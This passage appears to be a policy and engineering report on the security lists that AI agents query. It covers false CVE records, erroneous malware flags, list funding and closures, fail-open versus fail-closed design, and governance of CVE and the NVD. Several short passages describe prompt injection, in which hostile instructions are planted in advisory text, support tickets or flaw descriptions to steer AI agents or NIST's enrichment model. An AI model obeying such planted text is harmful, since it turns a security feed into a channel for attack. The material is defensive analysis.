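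The server owners received abuse complaints from their internet providers. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) says researchers helped trace the real source, which was shut off on 7 November. The Tor Project reported that the attack took only a few Tor servers offline briefly and didn't affect users. A business could try something similar against a competitor, for example by reporting its shop as a phishing site. There seems to be no public record of anyone getting a rival onto Google Safe Browsing that way, though the victim might never learn who had reported it.

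A record could also contain hostile instructions to an agent, as a web page can. There seems to be no public case of this in a CVE record or package advisory. Przymus and colleagues cite attacks through similar channels, including support tickets written to trigger actions by AI tools, and demonstrations against GitLab's and GitHub's assistants. Package advisories can include free text from outsiders. For example, OpenSSF's merged malware reports include each source's description, and GitHub stores the full record when it imports one.

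*AuthRank* (2025) tested whether false documents could mislead an AI system that answers questions about security threats. A single planted document made the system give a wrong answer about a web domain, and ranking documents by the credibility of their source corrected this. That defence would probably have failed against the SQLite batch, because the false records came from MITRE and the NVD, which any such ranking would rate as credible. A harness can reduce the risk of hostile text more directly by giving the agent only the package name, version range and severity, but the agent would lose explanations that might help it make a repair.

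An attacker might also want to remove a true entry so that safeguards let a malicious package or a vulnerable version through. There seems to be no documented case of this either. MITRE requires evidence before it withdraws a record, which annoyed Hipp but makes such an attack harder. The requirement also protects users from vendors that want to hide an embarrassing flaw. MITRE could have marked the SQLite records as disputed as soon as Hipp complained, then withdrawn them after checking. This would have warned readers within hours without making true entries easier to remove.

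### Honest mistakes

On 23 July 2025 npm removed stylus, a widely used package for writing web page style sheets, although it contained no malware. Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage* explains that an account associated with stylus had published a different package that was malicious. npm banned the account, and all the account's packages were then marked as malicious, including in GitHub's Advisory Database. It is unclear whether a person or a program made that decision.

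npm replaced stylus with an empty placeholder, so projects that needed the package could no longer build. The developers of stylus got it back after about 12 hours by working with GitHub and npm and drawing attention to the problem on social media. Organisations that kept their own copies of npm packages had a shorter outage or none, although such copies, like public mirrors, can also preserve real malware.

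A similar mistake in 2018 gave attackers an opening. A spammer had copied the description of timed-out, a legitimate package, so npm's spam system linked the package's author to the spam. An npm employee removed the author and all the author's packages without investigating further. npm reported that the error became clear within 60 seconds and that it restored most of the packages quickly. But InfoQ (2018) reported that other people had already published packages under some of the vacant names and that users had installed them. npm found that none of the replacements were malicious. In the stylus case, the placeholder prevented attackers from taking the name.

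The registry's own tools can also cause mistakes. In June 2026, a bug caused npm to put the same kind of security placeholder on at least 13 packages with one-character names, such as "c" and "3". Older versions remained available, and npm corrected the error the same day (Gooding, 2026, *npm Tooling Bug Incorrectly Marks One-Character Packages as Security Holders*).

Websites can take longer to clear. In October 2025 Google Safe Browsing flagged sites belonging to Immich, an open-source photo application. Rasmussen (2025), in *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous*, writes that the developers waited a few days before realising the warning wouldn't go away on its own. To request a review, they had to register with Google's service for site owners. Google cleared the domain a day or two later, then flagged it again as soon as the developers created another test site. One flagged subdomain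 affected the whole domain, so the team planned to move its test sites to a separate one.

| False match | Time to correction |
|---|---|
| stylus, 2025 | About 12 hours |
| One-character npm packages, 2026 | The same day |
| Immich's websites, 2025 | A day or two after the appeal, then flagged again |
| CVE-2026-51302, 2026 | Just under four days at MITRE, more than three weeks in OSV |

These cases are probably not typical, because people write about mistakes that affect many users or take a long time to fix. In July 2026 the owner of a small site complained in *Possible increase in false positive "Fraudulent Website Warning" detections in Safari (2026)* that Apple's browser had flagged the site shortly after its launch, and then its replacement. A new site has few users to defend it. If its visitors are mostly agents, which don't write to the owner about a warning, the owner may take even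 longer to notice.

npm now has a more formal way to correct its automatic malware checks. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm scans new packages before making them available, and the publisher of a blocked package may receive a notice with an option to appeal. npm is also introducing a label for legitimate packages, such as security tools, that resemble malware.

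### Which defences would have stopped the SQLite batch

GitHub built three protections into its import of malware reports in case its upstream source, OpenSSF's list, supplies false ones. It caps the number of advisories one import can create, and if an import exceeds the cap, GitHub publishes none of it and alerts an engineer. It links each advisory to the exact change in OpenSSF's list that it came from. It can also withdraw everything from one import at once. These protections don't cover the CVE records in the SQLite case, but MITRE or the NVD could use the same methods.

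| Defence | Against the SQLite batch | Against one false malware report about a popular package |
|---|---|---|
| Batch cap | Probably too few records to trigger it | Useless |
| Provenance | Helps to find the related records afterwards | Helps to find out who reported it |
| Whole-batch rollback | Removes the records quickly once somebody notices | Works, but also removes true entries from the same import |
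| Human review | Works if the reviewer checks the source code | Works if the reviewer examines the package |
| Vendor's confirmation | Works | Unreliable, because the publisher may be the attacker |
| Reproduction | Works | Requires running or analysing the package safely |

Numbering authorities published an average of about 320 CVE records a day in 2026. All 55 advisories would have added only about 17% to one day's total, and MITRE spread the records over several days. GitHub's example of a suspicious import is five times the usual volume. A cap for each project or source would have been more likely to flag them, since dozens of serious SQLite flaws from one new account are unusual. But it would have delayed real discoveries too, because AI tools can now find many flaws in one program at once.

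A cap on volume can't stop a single well-chosen false entry. The stylus advisory was one entry, and it stopped builds around the world for half a day. An attacker could do the same with one convincing report about a package that many projects use. A cap can even help an attacker who floods the upstream source with junk, because the cap halts the import and real malware reports don't get through until an engineer restarts it.

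Provenance would have helped with the clean-up, because the records linked to the same GitHub account. MITRE rejected the batch together, much like a rollback. But a rollback at the source doesn't reach copies that fail to import withdrawals, as the OSV entry shows.

Human review has had mixed results. Khartskhaev rejected two of the records after reading the code and trying the demonstration, while the people or programs that scored CVE-2026-51302 seem to have relied on its description. NIST had cut back its review of new records, which made such checks less likely. GitHub requires a reviewer to approve a vulnerability before Dependabot sends alerts, which would have protected Dependabot's users if the reviewer checked more than the description.

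Requiring the vendor's confirmation would have stopped the batch at the start, because SQLite lists real flaws on its own website and none of these were there. But confirming reports takes work from developers, who are often volunteers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's AI scanner. Those reports weren't necessarily invented, but somebody still had to assess each one. Some vendors never reply, and others deny real flaws. A database could therefore publish a record without confirmation and label it "unconfirmed by the vendor", so that a harness can warn the agent without telling it to make a repair.

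Trying to reproduce the flaws would also have exposed the batch. None of the six demonstrations that JFrog described in detail caused the claimed memory error. But some real flaws are much harder to reproduce, for instance because they require special hardware, and a demonstration from a stranger could itself be malicious. A simpler first step is to check automatically whether the named functions and line numbers exist in the named version, which would have caught three of the six records. However, a forger could pass this check by citing real code.

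A harness can also wait before it lets an agent repair a newly listed flaw, unless the vendor has confirmed the flaw or attackers are already exploiting it. The SQLite records stood at MITRE for less than four days, so a four-day wait would have been long enough. The harness should count from when it first received the record, because stated publication times are often wrong, as *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* (Gooding, 2026) reports. It should also check the original CVE record before the agent changes any code, since a copy may still list a flaw that MITRE has rejected.

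## Funding, attacks and closures

Checking reports and correcting bad entries requires paid staff. A list that runs out of money or comes under attack may stop responding, stop adding entries, or return the same answer to every query. A safeguard that uses the list can treat some of these failures as normal results.

### Who pays for the lists

| List | Who pays | Terms for programs that query it |
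|---|---|---|
| CVE list | CISA, through a contract with MITRE | Free to download and reuse |
| NVD | NIST, and formerly CISA | Free; 5 requests per 30 seconds, or 50 with a free key |
| SDN list | US Treasury | Free to download |
| GitHub Advisory Database | GitHub | Free to reuse with credit |
| Google Safe Browsing | Google | Free for non-commercial use; businesses pay for Web Risk |
| VirusTotal | Google and paying customers | Free tier of 4 requests a minute and 500 a day, not for commercial products |
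| Spamhaus | Mainly sales of data through a related company | Free for small, non-commercial users |
| abuse.ch | Sponsors and sales through Spamhaus's data service | Free key for non-commercial use |
| OpenSanctions | Sales of data licences | Free for non-commercial use; businesses pay |

The free tiers suit a person or a small project better than a company that runs many agents. If 1,000 agents each look up 20 files a day, that is 20,000 lookups, 40 times VirusTotal's free daily limit. The company can pay, or download a list whose maintainer allows it and run the lookups itself. A local copy also keeps working when the maintainer's server is down, but new entries don't appear in it until the next refresh.

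Funding figures are public mainly for the government lists, and even those often include other spending. HigherGov, a database of US government contracts, lists an order to MITRE worth up to $57.8 million between April 2024 and March 2026, or about $30 million a year. CVE alone costs less than this, because MITRE has said that the contract also covers related programmes, and HigherGov lists an earlier order that combined CVE with general engineering work.

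The NVD is much cheaper. It lost a contribution of nearly $3.8 million from CISA that was about half of its funding, which implies a budget of roughly $7.6 million a year. Congress gave the Treasury office that includes OFAC about $227 million for 2024, but that money also pays for intelligence work and other programmes.

Google and GitHub don't publish what their lists cost to run. Either company could restrict its list without asking the people who depend on it. But both use their lists in their own products, so they have a reason to maintain them.

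### The CVE contract

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE Board, which advises the CVE programme, that its contract to run the programme would expire the next day. MITRE would keep the existing records online but add no new ones, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). CISA at first confirmed that the contract was due to expire, but used an option to extend it that night, as ITPro's *MITRE CVE program handed last minute reprieve amid funding lapse concerns* reported. The extension lasted 11 months.

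CISA denies that it was short of money. Its *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* says there was "no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue". A CISA official later blamed a broad review of contracts, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported that CISA was facing large cuts at the time and had already ended several other contracts or let them lapse. These accounts are compatible, because an agency can have the money and still fail to approve the spending in time. Whatever the cause, a lapse in the contract would have stopped new CVE records.

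A safeguard might not have detected the halt, because a lookup for a new flaw would have returned no match. At the November 2026 rate, a 30-day halt would leave out about 17,000 flaws.

Much of the information would still have existed. Board members told The Record (*Future of CVE Program in limbo*) that about 90% of the database's material comes from voluntary contributors around the world. OSV and the GitHub Advisory Database could also have kept adding package flaws without CVE identifiers. VulnCheck reserved blocks of identifiers in case the numbering system stopped. But safeguards that relied only on CVE records would have had to gather information about new flaws from hundreds of separate sources.

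The CVE program is no longer in immediate danger of losing its funding. The CVE Board's minutes for 21 January (2026) record that there was "no funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well beyond that month. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported in March that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Pete Allor, a board member, said he understood that CVE no longer competed for leftover money in CISA's budget and now had protected funding.

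The contract remains secret, even from the board. At the January meeting, a board member asked again to see it, and MITRE's staff again said they couldn't provide it. CSO Online reported that MITRE cited legal protections and that a freedom of information request had gone unanswered.

HigherGov lists a separate order to MITRE for CVE support, worth $8.2 million and due to end on 31 August 2026, but it is unclear how this relates to the main contract. Companies that build safeguards on CVE data therefore can't tell when the next renewal is due. CISA has since proposed a new framework for the programme. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) lists the framework's four areas of change as governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records, which do not include funding.

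Government shutdowns are another risk for lists that depend on yearly budgets. During the 43-day US shutdown of October and November 2025, CISA planned to send home about two-thirds of its staff. It still added flaws to the KEV catalog, including one in Microsoft's update server on 24 October. Any delay the shutdown added at the NVD would be hard to separate from its existing backlog.

### Automated traffic at package registries

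Package registries have a different funding problem, because their workload grows with every download while most of their users pay nothing. Safeguards rely on registries to remove malware, to supply the upload times that waiting periods use, and to identify the latest release for tools such as the one Sharma and colleagues built.

In September 2025 eight organisations, including those behind PyPI, Maven Central (for Java) and crates.io (for Rust), published the joint statement *Open infrastructure is not free* (Eclipse Foundation, 2025). They wrote that a few organisations were paying most of the costs while companies ran huge automated workloads, often without keeping copies of what they downloaded. They added that AI agents were causing a further "explosion" of automated use, much of it wasteful, but called the situation "not (yet) a crisis".

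Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, counted 9.8 trillion downloads from the four largest registries in 2025, 67% more than in 2024. Sonatype's *When OSS Growth Meets Gravity* reports that downloads rose by about 51% at PyPI and 19% at Maven Central. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026) forecasts more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026 across over 20 registries, which looks low given that four of them nearly reached that total a year earlier. The registries still run mainly on donated infrastructure, small paid teams and volunteers.

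The share of this traffic that comes from agents is unknown. The Eclipse Foundation's *Scaling the Open VSX Registry responsibly with rate limiting* says that one developer with dozens of agents and automated workflows can create as much load as twenty or more traditional users, but it gives no measurements. Cloud providers accounted for 86% of Maven Central's traffic in 2025, but that figure includes ordinary build systems and security scanners as well as agents.

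A broader measurement suggests agents were still a small part of the problem that year. According to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), the security company Human Security found that AI-driven web traffic nearly tripled in 2025, but that agents and AI browsers made up a tiny percentage of the total. That study covered the whole web, and coding agents may use registries much more heavily than other sites. Sonatype asks toolmakers to identify their tools in each request. If harness makers did so, registries could measure agent traffic instead of guessing.

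Registries have begun to limit heavy users. Maven Central returns error 429, "Too Many Requests", and blocks them briefly. If the traffic continues, the blocks can last up to 30 days, according to Sonatype's *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits*. Sonatype warns that retrying usually makes things worse. Agents often retry after an error, so an agent's harness should enforce a pause and keep copies of downloaded packages.

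An agent can also hit a registry's request limit because of other people's traffic. Many customers of a cloud service may reach the registry through one shared network address, and Sonatype explains that they then look like a single heavy user. A small firm's agent could be blocked after one request. If it then searches for the package elsewhere, it may find a mirror that still carries malware.

Some registries are starting to charge. Since 1 October 2026, Maven Central has required a paid subscription from companies that publish packages supporting a commercial product, according to Sonatype's *Maven Central Publishing Limits*. OpenSSF wants companies that depend on registries to pay for them and individuals to keep free access. More money could improve safety by paying for more staff, which might have shortened the 72 minutes PyPI took to act on the first report of the March attack on LiteLLM.

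### Lists that closed

Email blocklists are older than most of the lists that agents use, and several have closed. ORDB listed mail servers that forwarded email for anyone, which spammers exploited. Its volunteers closed it on 18 December 2006. In a closing notice quoted in *Status of relays.ordb.org* (2007), they said that they were busy with other parts of their lives and that spammers had changed tactics.

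Many mail servers kept querying ORDB after it closed. For 15 months their queries timed out and mail still arrived. Then, on 25 March 2008, ORDB began answering "listed" to every query, and mail servers that still used it rejected all incoming email, Siles reported the next day in *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses* (2008). *Help, we're listed on ORDB!* (2008) explains that blocklists do this to stop leftover queries. Siles noted that many filters used ORDB by default, so some administrators may never have chosen it.

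The closure of another list, AHBL, ended the same way in January 2015. In CircleID's *When DNSBLs Go Bad* (2015), John Levine, who runs a small blocklist, describes how hard it is to stop old clients from sending queries. Some administrators had misspelled the name of his list. He answered their queries with long delays and then with false listings, but the same machines were still sending queries years later.

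*RFC 6471 DNSBL Practice* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012), a guide for people who run DNS blocklists, forbids listing the whole internet when a list closes. It recommends giving at least a month's warning. It also advises keeping the list's domain name registered indefinitely, because whoever buys it next can answer all the remaining queries. Even a buyer with no ill intent may point every name under the domain to a "for sale" page, and a careless client will then read each reply as a match.

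The security company Proofpoint closed SORBS, a blocklist founded in 2001, more gently. SORBS's founder announced that Proofpoint would empty the list and then move the domain to special servers for closed services (full message in Sullivan (2024), *SORBS is gone*). SORBS went offline on 5 June 2024. heise online's *Blocked out* reported that spammers were trying to acquire its domain.

Emptying the SORBS list avoided blocking anybody's email, but it made listed addresses appear to have been cleared. HetrixTools, a service that alerts customers when their servers are on a blocklist, recorded some addresses as newly removed and did not learn why until two days later (HetrixTools, 2024). An agent's safeguard could likewise treat every address as clean.

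Levine's remedy is to query two test addresses, like those Spamhaus provides. By convention, a working list includes 127.0.0.2 but not 127.0.0.1.

| 127.0.0.2 | 127.0.0.1 | What the safeguard should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | Not listed | The list is answering properly |
| Not listed | Not listed | The list is empty or has closed |
| Listed | Listed | The list is answering "listed" to everything |
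| Not listed | Listed | The list is broken |

Levine suggested testing once a week. An agent can open thousands of pages in that time, so a harness should test much more often, perhaps every few minutes. The harness could test OSV similarly by looking up a known malicious package, such as "reuests", and a known harmless one.

This test can't detect a list that has stopped receiving new entries, because the test entries are still there. To catch this, the harness would have to check the age of the newest entry. Numbering authorities published more than 500 CVE records a day in November 2026, so a full day without a new one would be a clear warning. A sanctions list can go several days without a change, so for that the harness should check when it last reached OFAC's server.

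### Attacks on maintainers

In March 2013 attackers tried to knock Spamhaus offline by flooding it with traffic. They sent queries to thousands of badly configured DNS servers and forged the sender's address, so the servers sent their much larger replies to Spamhaus. A query of about 36 bytes could produce a reply of about 3,000 bytes, according to Cloudflare, which helped with the defence. The traffic reportedly peaked at 300 gigabits a second, a record at the time. Spamhaus had recently added Cyberbunker, a Dutch hosting company, to its blocklist, and a Dutch court later convicted a man linked to the company for his part in the attack.

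The flood took down Spamhaus's website, but its blocklists kept working because Spamhaus distributes them through many servers around the world. In a less well-known part of the attack, a network linked to Cyberbunker announced a false route to one of Spamhaus's DNS servers, sending some queries to a fake server that reported every address as listed. The Dutch hosting company Greenhost noticed when its mail servers began rejecting legitimate email.

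The two test queries would have exposed the impostor. Safe Browsing and OSV are also partly protected because they answer over encrypted connections, where an impostor normally can't prove that it is the real server. The safeguard's connection would then fail instead of returning a false answer.

A company can also attack a list in court. In 2006 e360, an email marketing company in Illinois, sued Spamhaus for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus, then based in Britain, stopped defending the case because it didn't accept the court's authority, and the judge awarded e360 $11.7 million by default. The judge refused e360's later request to suspend the domain spamhaus.org, a step that would have cut off lookups for mail servers everywhere.

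An appeals court threw out the damages award against Spamhaus in 2007 and told the lower court to recalculate it. The lower court awarded $27,002, which the appeals court reduced to three dollars in 2011. The case took five years, and a small maintainer might have removed the disputed entry to avoid the legal expense.

US law gives maintainers considerable protection from lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields companies that give others the technical means to block material they consider objectionable. In 2009 a federal appeals court applied it to Kaspersky, a security company whose software had blocked programs from the advertising company Zango.

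In 2019, however, the same court ruled that Malwarebytes, another security company, could lose its immunity if it had blocked a rival's software to harm that rival. In 2023 the court held that calling the rival's programs "malicious" and a "threat" could be a factual claim, which the rival could try to prove false. A company that sells agents and keeps its own blocklist could face a similar lawsuit if it blocked a competitor's website or package.

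Section 230 also protects some lists better than others. It was written for tools that restrict access to material, and a payee on a sanctions list isn't material. A CVE record describes a flaw without blocking anything, so its author might have to rely on other defences, such as truth. The law doesn't prevent lawsuits in other countries.

### What a safeguard should do when a list fails

| Failure | What the safeguard receives | What happens if it misreads the answer |
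|---|---|---|
| The server is silent, like ORDB before 2008 | No reply | It allows or blocks everything, depending on its settings |
| The list is empty, like SORBS | "Not listed" | It allows everything |
| The list matches everything, like ORDB in 2008 | "Listed" | It blocks everything |
| The safeguard has exceeded a query limit | An error code | It blocks everything if it reads the code as a match |
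| The list has stopped growing, as CVE nearly did | Normal answers | It allows new threats |

A setting to fail open or closed takes effect only if the safeguard detects the failure. In 2024, Spamhaus warned some users that "all or none" of their email could be blocked if they didn't change their set-up. A harness can also monitor its own results. If it normally blocks 1% of items and suddenly blocks all of them, the list has probably failed.

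Once the harness detects that a list has failed, whether it should delay actions depends on how many harmless ones it would delay for each harmful one the list would have stopped. The table gives rough figures per million actions. The 16% is the share of new scam sites that Safe Browsing flagged in the test by Kaur and colleagues, and the other inputs are assumptions.

| Action | Harmful actions | Share the list would catch | Harmless actions delayed per harmful one stopped |
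|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a new package | 1,000 | 60% | About 1,700 |
| Opening a page | 100 | 16% | About 62,000 |
| Making a payment | 10 | 99% | About 101,000 |

On these figures, failing closed is worthwhile for packages if a malicious install costs more than about 1,700 times as much as a delay. If a delay costs $5 in lost work, the threshold is about $8,300. Stolen access keys can easily cost a firm more than that. An attacker who causes an outage can release malware at the same time, so the proportion of harmful packages may be higher than usual during the outage.

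New installs should therefore fail closed, but the agent can keep using versions it has already checked. It can also install a version that has been in the registry for several days, because this waiting period relies on the registry to remove malware and doesn't require the list. If the agent needs an urgent security fix, a person can decide whether to install it.

When a blocklist feed goes down, letting the agent keep reading web pages (failing open) usually does less harm than blocking them (failing closed). The feeds miss most new scams even when they work, so an outage removes only a little protection, while failing closed stops nearly all of the agent's research. The harness should still block downloads, password entry and purchases until the feed returns, because that is where a bad page can do serious damage.

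Payments should fail closed mainly because a firm has no legal right to pay a blocked person during an outage, and because it usually can't reverse a cryptocurrency transfer. The cost figures alone are inconclusive. If delaying a payment costs ten cents, failing closed saves money when a violation costs more than about $10,000. BitGo paid about $540 per violation, but the maximum penalty is far higher.

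A firm can avoid most of these delays by keeping its own copy of the SDN list and checking it against OFAC's published hash. During a short outage, the harness could screen payments against that morning's copy, though it might miss someone OFAC listed that afternoon. The agent should hold its payments if the copy is several days old or if the list suddenly matches every payee. In the second case, it should not report the payees as blocked, because a bank might then freeze their money by mistake.

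## Who should govern the lists once agents depend on them

A harness can hold a payment when a list fails, but it can't make a maintainer correct a false entry or hire more reviewers. The case for giving maintainers formal duties runs as follows:

1. Agents act on list entries without a person reviewing them.
2. Many agents rely on the same few lists.
3. One error or outage therefore affects many agents at once.
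4. Maintainers have no legal duty to these users.
5. Governments should therefore set duties for maintainers, such as deadlines for correcting entries.

### How well the argument holds up

Some agents act on list entries without checking with a person. GitHub's coding agent tries to fix whatever the Advisory Database reports before anyone sees its work, and Coinbase's wallets automatically block payments to listed addresses. But many agents, including those Bagmar and Saraf tested, query no list, so duties for maintainers would not protect those agents' users. More agents are starting to use lists as companies turn on lookups by default, which GitHub has done for Claude and Codex.

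Agents rely on the same lists most obviously for packages, because GitHub's database and OSV copy from each other. They do so less for web pages, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic use different checks. For US sanctions, everyone has to use OFAC's list because it determines whom Americans may pay.

Errors spread, as when npm wrongly removed the stylus package and stopped builds around the world. But there seems to be no public case of one bad entry causing many agents to do damage. Sharing a list affects how many firms lose protection at once more than how often each firm loses it. Suppose 1,000 firms use one list that fails on 1% of days. All 1,000 lose protection together on three or four days a year, which averages to ten firms a day. If the firms were split evenly among ten independent lists of the same quality, the average would be the same, but all 1,000 would almost never lose protection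 at once. An attacker who planned to release malware during an outage would much prefer the single list. But ten lists that had to share one list's budget would probably each fail more often.

The premise about legal duties is mostly true of free lists. Companies that pay for Web Risk have a contract with Google, and people on the SDN list can petition for removal. A firm whose agent relies on a free CVE record has no comparable rights, and no federal law formally establishes the CVE programme.

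Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would also require that maintainers can prevent the harm at lower cost than anyone else. Legal scholars call the party in that position the cheapest cost avoider, and which party that is depends on the failure. MITRE could have exposed the invented SQLite flaws by emailing SQLite's developers, which would have taken far less work than having thousands of firms check the records. But only the company that builds a harness can make it query a list.

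### CISA's plan to keep CVE

Most of the public debate concerns the CVE programme, which CISA funds and wants to keep. CISA (2025) argues that privatising the programme would weaken it as a public good. Software companies can lose sales or reputation when they disclose flaws, and a private body that depended on their contributions could come under pressure. CISA also promises to keep CVE data free. Andersen, in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, goes further, writing that private control "would put American lives and infrastructure at risk".

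The concern about conflicts of interest is reasonable, since some vendors deny real flaws. But CISA's plan leaves the programme dependent on one agency, whose contract with MITRE nearly lapsed in 2025. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that cuts to CISA's budget have led some experts to ask whether another organisation should take over. The programme's board can't do so. *CVE at a Crossroads* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, 2025) points out that MITRE created the board, which has no legal standing of its own and can only recommend changes. CISA has 3 of the board's 24 seats, but runZero, a security company, notes that the agency has much more influence than that because it pays for the whole programme.

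In September 2026 CISA published a framework for improving the quality of CVE records and the programme behind them. Its suggested measures include how quickly the programme makes decisions, how reliably its systems run, what share of records meet defined criteria, and how often records need correcting after publication. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, notes that the framework sets no targets or deadlines. Some of the measures would also be hard to interpret, since a low correction rate, for example, could mean that records are accurate or that nobody corrects the errors.

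Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told Starks that CISA could already calculate many of these measures but doesn't publish them. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on product identifiers, said the framework does nothing about the "huge and growing percentage" of new records with no machine-readable software identifier. For agents, this is the more serious omission. CISA reported in 2025 that 79.9% of active numbering authorities included a severity score and a type of weakness in their records, but it didn't report how many identified the product in a form that a lookup can use.

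The programme has begun to tighten some rules. According to minutes from September 2026, the CVE Board plans to vote on requiring a separate identifier for each flaw. If one record covers two flaws, the first fixed in version 2.1 and the second in 2.3, but gives only one range ending at 2.1, a safeguard will pass version 2.2 even though it still has the second flaw. The board also asked for escalating penalties for numbering authorities that break the rules, from a notice and retraining to removal from the programme.

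The CVE Consumer Working Group, made up of people who use CVE data, is drafting quality measures that a program can compute. Its *CVE Data Quality Assessment Framework* starts from the tasks people do with the records and identifies what information each task needs and how it can fail. The group could treat an agent's package lookup as one such task.

### Plans to share control of CVE

Some members of the CVE Board want the programme to move to an independent non-profit. They formed the CVE Foundation in August 2024 and announced it during the funding scare of April 2025. Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’* (2025) describes it as a body that could take over collecting and managing the records. A non-profit could raise money from several sources, and its board could have real authority over staff and spending. But it would need either CISA's cooperation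 or a rival numbering system, and it would have to find donors without depending on the software companies whose flaws it records.

Two Democratic members of Congress, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, proposed keeping CVE within the US government and establishing it in law. According to Government Executive, their amendment to the yearly defence bill would have created a 15-member board to set the programme's policies. CISA, NIST and the top-level CVE authorities would have had permanent seats, with rotating seats for industry, researchers and foreign governments. The amendment would also have required a ten-year plan to modernise CVE and the NVD, according to runZero. The House Rules Committee didn't select the amendment, so it never got a floor vote.

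Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek propose a larger change on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. An international body would take over CVE's records and identifiers as a Global Vulnerability Catalog. The body would only assign identifiers and maintain the catalog. National or regional programmes would do everything else, such as tracking which flaws attackers are using and setting deadlines for repairs.

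The catalog's new board would control the budget and oversee management, which the current CVE Board does not do. It would have a fixed size and fixed terms, and its members would include representatives of several governments as well as companies, researchers and software users. The US is now the only government represented on the CVE Board, and some members have served since 1999.

Leiserson and colleagues expect most of the money to come from governments and philanthropies. A company that paid would be subsidising competitors who use the same free data, so companies have little reason to contribute enough. Leiserson and colleagues would accept industry money if no small group of companies supplied too much of it and no donor could influence the records. Governments could, for instance, pay dues tied to board seats or proportional to the number of catalog entries that concern their countries.

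International funding would make the catalog less dependent on any one budget, but negotiating it could take years. The US would have to give up control, and other governments would have to start paying for something they now get for free. Governments can also withhold dues during a dispute. The paper recommends a slow transition because even a short interruption would affect defenders everywhere.

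### European lists and reporting duties

The EU requires its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to run the European Vulnerability Database (EUVD). The database adds information to CVE records and uses their identifiers, so a halt in CVE numbering would affect it. ENISA is trying to gain influence inside the CVE programme instead of replacing it. In November 2025 ENISA became a CVE Root, which oversees a group of numbering authorities. In August 2026 an ENISA official told Government Executive that the agency wants to become a top-level Root, the same rank as CISA and MITRE.

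GCVE, run by a cybersecurity centre in Luxembourg, is more independent. Its numbering authorities can issue their own identifiers without getting a block of numbers from a central body, so they could keep issuing them if CVE stopped. The disadvantage is that two authorities can give the same flaw different identifiers.

CVE's founders wanted to keep databases from giving the same flaw different names. In the 1990s, one security product called a flaw in a file-sharing system "nfs-guess" and another called it "NFS file handle guessing check". If six databases each use their own names, matching their entries can take up to 15 translation tables, one for each pair. A shared identifier makes these tables unnecessary. If a translation is missing, an agent may fix a flaw under one name and then report it as unfixed under another.

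| Plan for vulnerability records | Who would decide | Weakness it would address | Weakness it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA keeps CVE | CISA, with an advisory board | Pressure from software companies | Dependence on one agency's budget |
| CVE Foundation | A non-profit's board | Control by one government | No guaranteed income |
| Global Vulnerability Catalog | An international board | Dependence on one government's money | Slow negotiations and disputes over dues |
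| EUVD | ENISA | Europe's lack of its own database | Dependence on CVE identifiers |
| GCVE | Independent numbering authorities | A halt in central numbering | Several identifiers for one flaw |

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. They must send more details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through a single platform to national response teams and ENISA.

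These reports could help authorities learn of an attack sooner, because the manufacturer often hears of it first. But the reports aren't public, and ENISA adds a flaw to the EUVD only once it is publicly known and has a fix or workaround, and only if the manufacturer agrees. Secrecy keeps other attackers from learning about an unfixed flaw, but it also means an agent's lookup can return no match when the authorities already know of attacks.

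### What NIST asked about machine users

On 12 August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database for AI and "machine-consumable security data", as quoted by CyberScoop. Comments closed on 13 October. According to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), NIST asked whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores will be good enough. According to TechInformed, NIST also asked which tasks to automate, which tasks people should review, and what safeguards AI-generated repairs need.

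NIST has started on some of this work. *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, an AI tool for enriching records that the agency plans to release on GitHub. NIST is also revising the CPE naming standard. Better names would help every safeguard that matches records by product, but NIST would have to convert older records or leave them hard to match.

Some commentators wanted NIST to treat software as its main audience. One, Swarnam, told SecurityBrief UK that people will "increasingly not be the primary consumers of NVD data" and listed AI security agents among the new primary consumers. He wanted structured data and a record of each piece of information's source.

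*NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a guide for people who planned to comment, warns of four ways that AI enrichment could go wrong:

- A model could confidently assign the wrong product name or version range.
- It could miss an affected product, and nobody would notice because reviewers rarely check what a tool didn't flag.
- Later models could learn from its mistakes.
- An attacker could write a flaw's description so that it manipulates the model.

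The last of these could be especially harmful to agents. A harness might reject a suspicious description but accept the version range that NIST's model derived from it, because the range would appear in an official field.

The guide recommends that NIST publish error rates, label which data a person has reviewed, and offer corrections within a stated time. It also calls for human review of everything that affects compliance decisions. That would be hard, because so many compliance rules cite the NVD and NIST already can't keep up with new records. Measuring the error rate would take much less work. If reviewers checked 400 randomly chosen records and found 40 wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 7% and 13%. At the pace the Commerce Department's inspector general estimated for enrichment, checking 400 records would take NIST's team less than two days.

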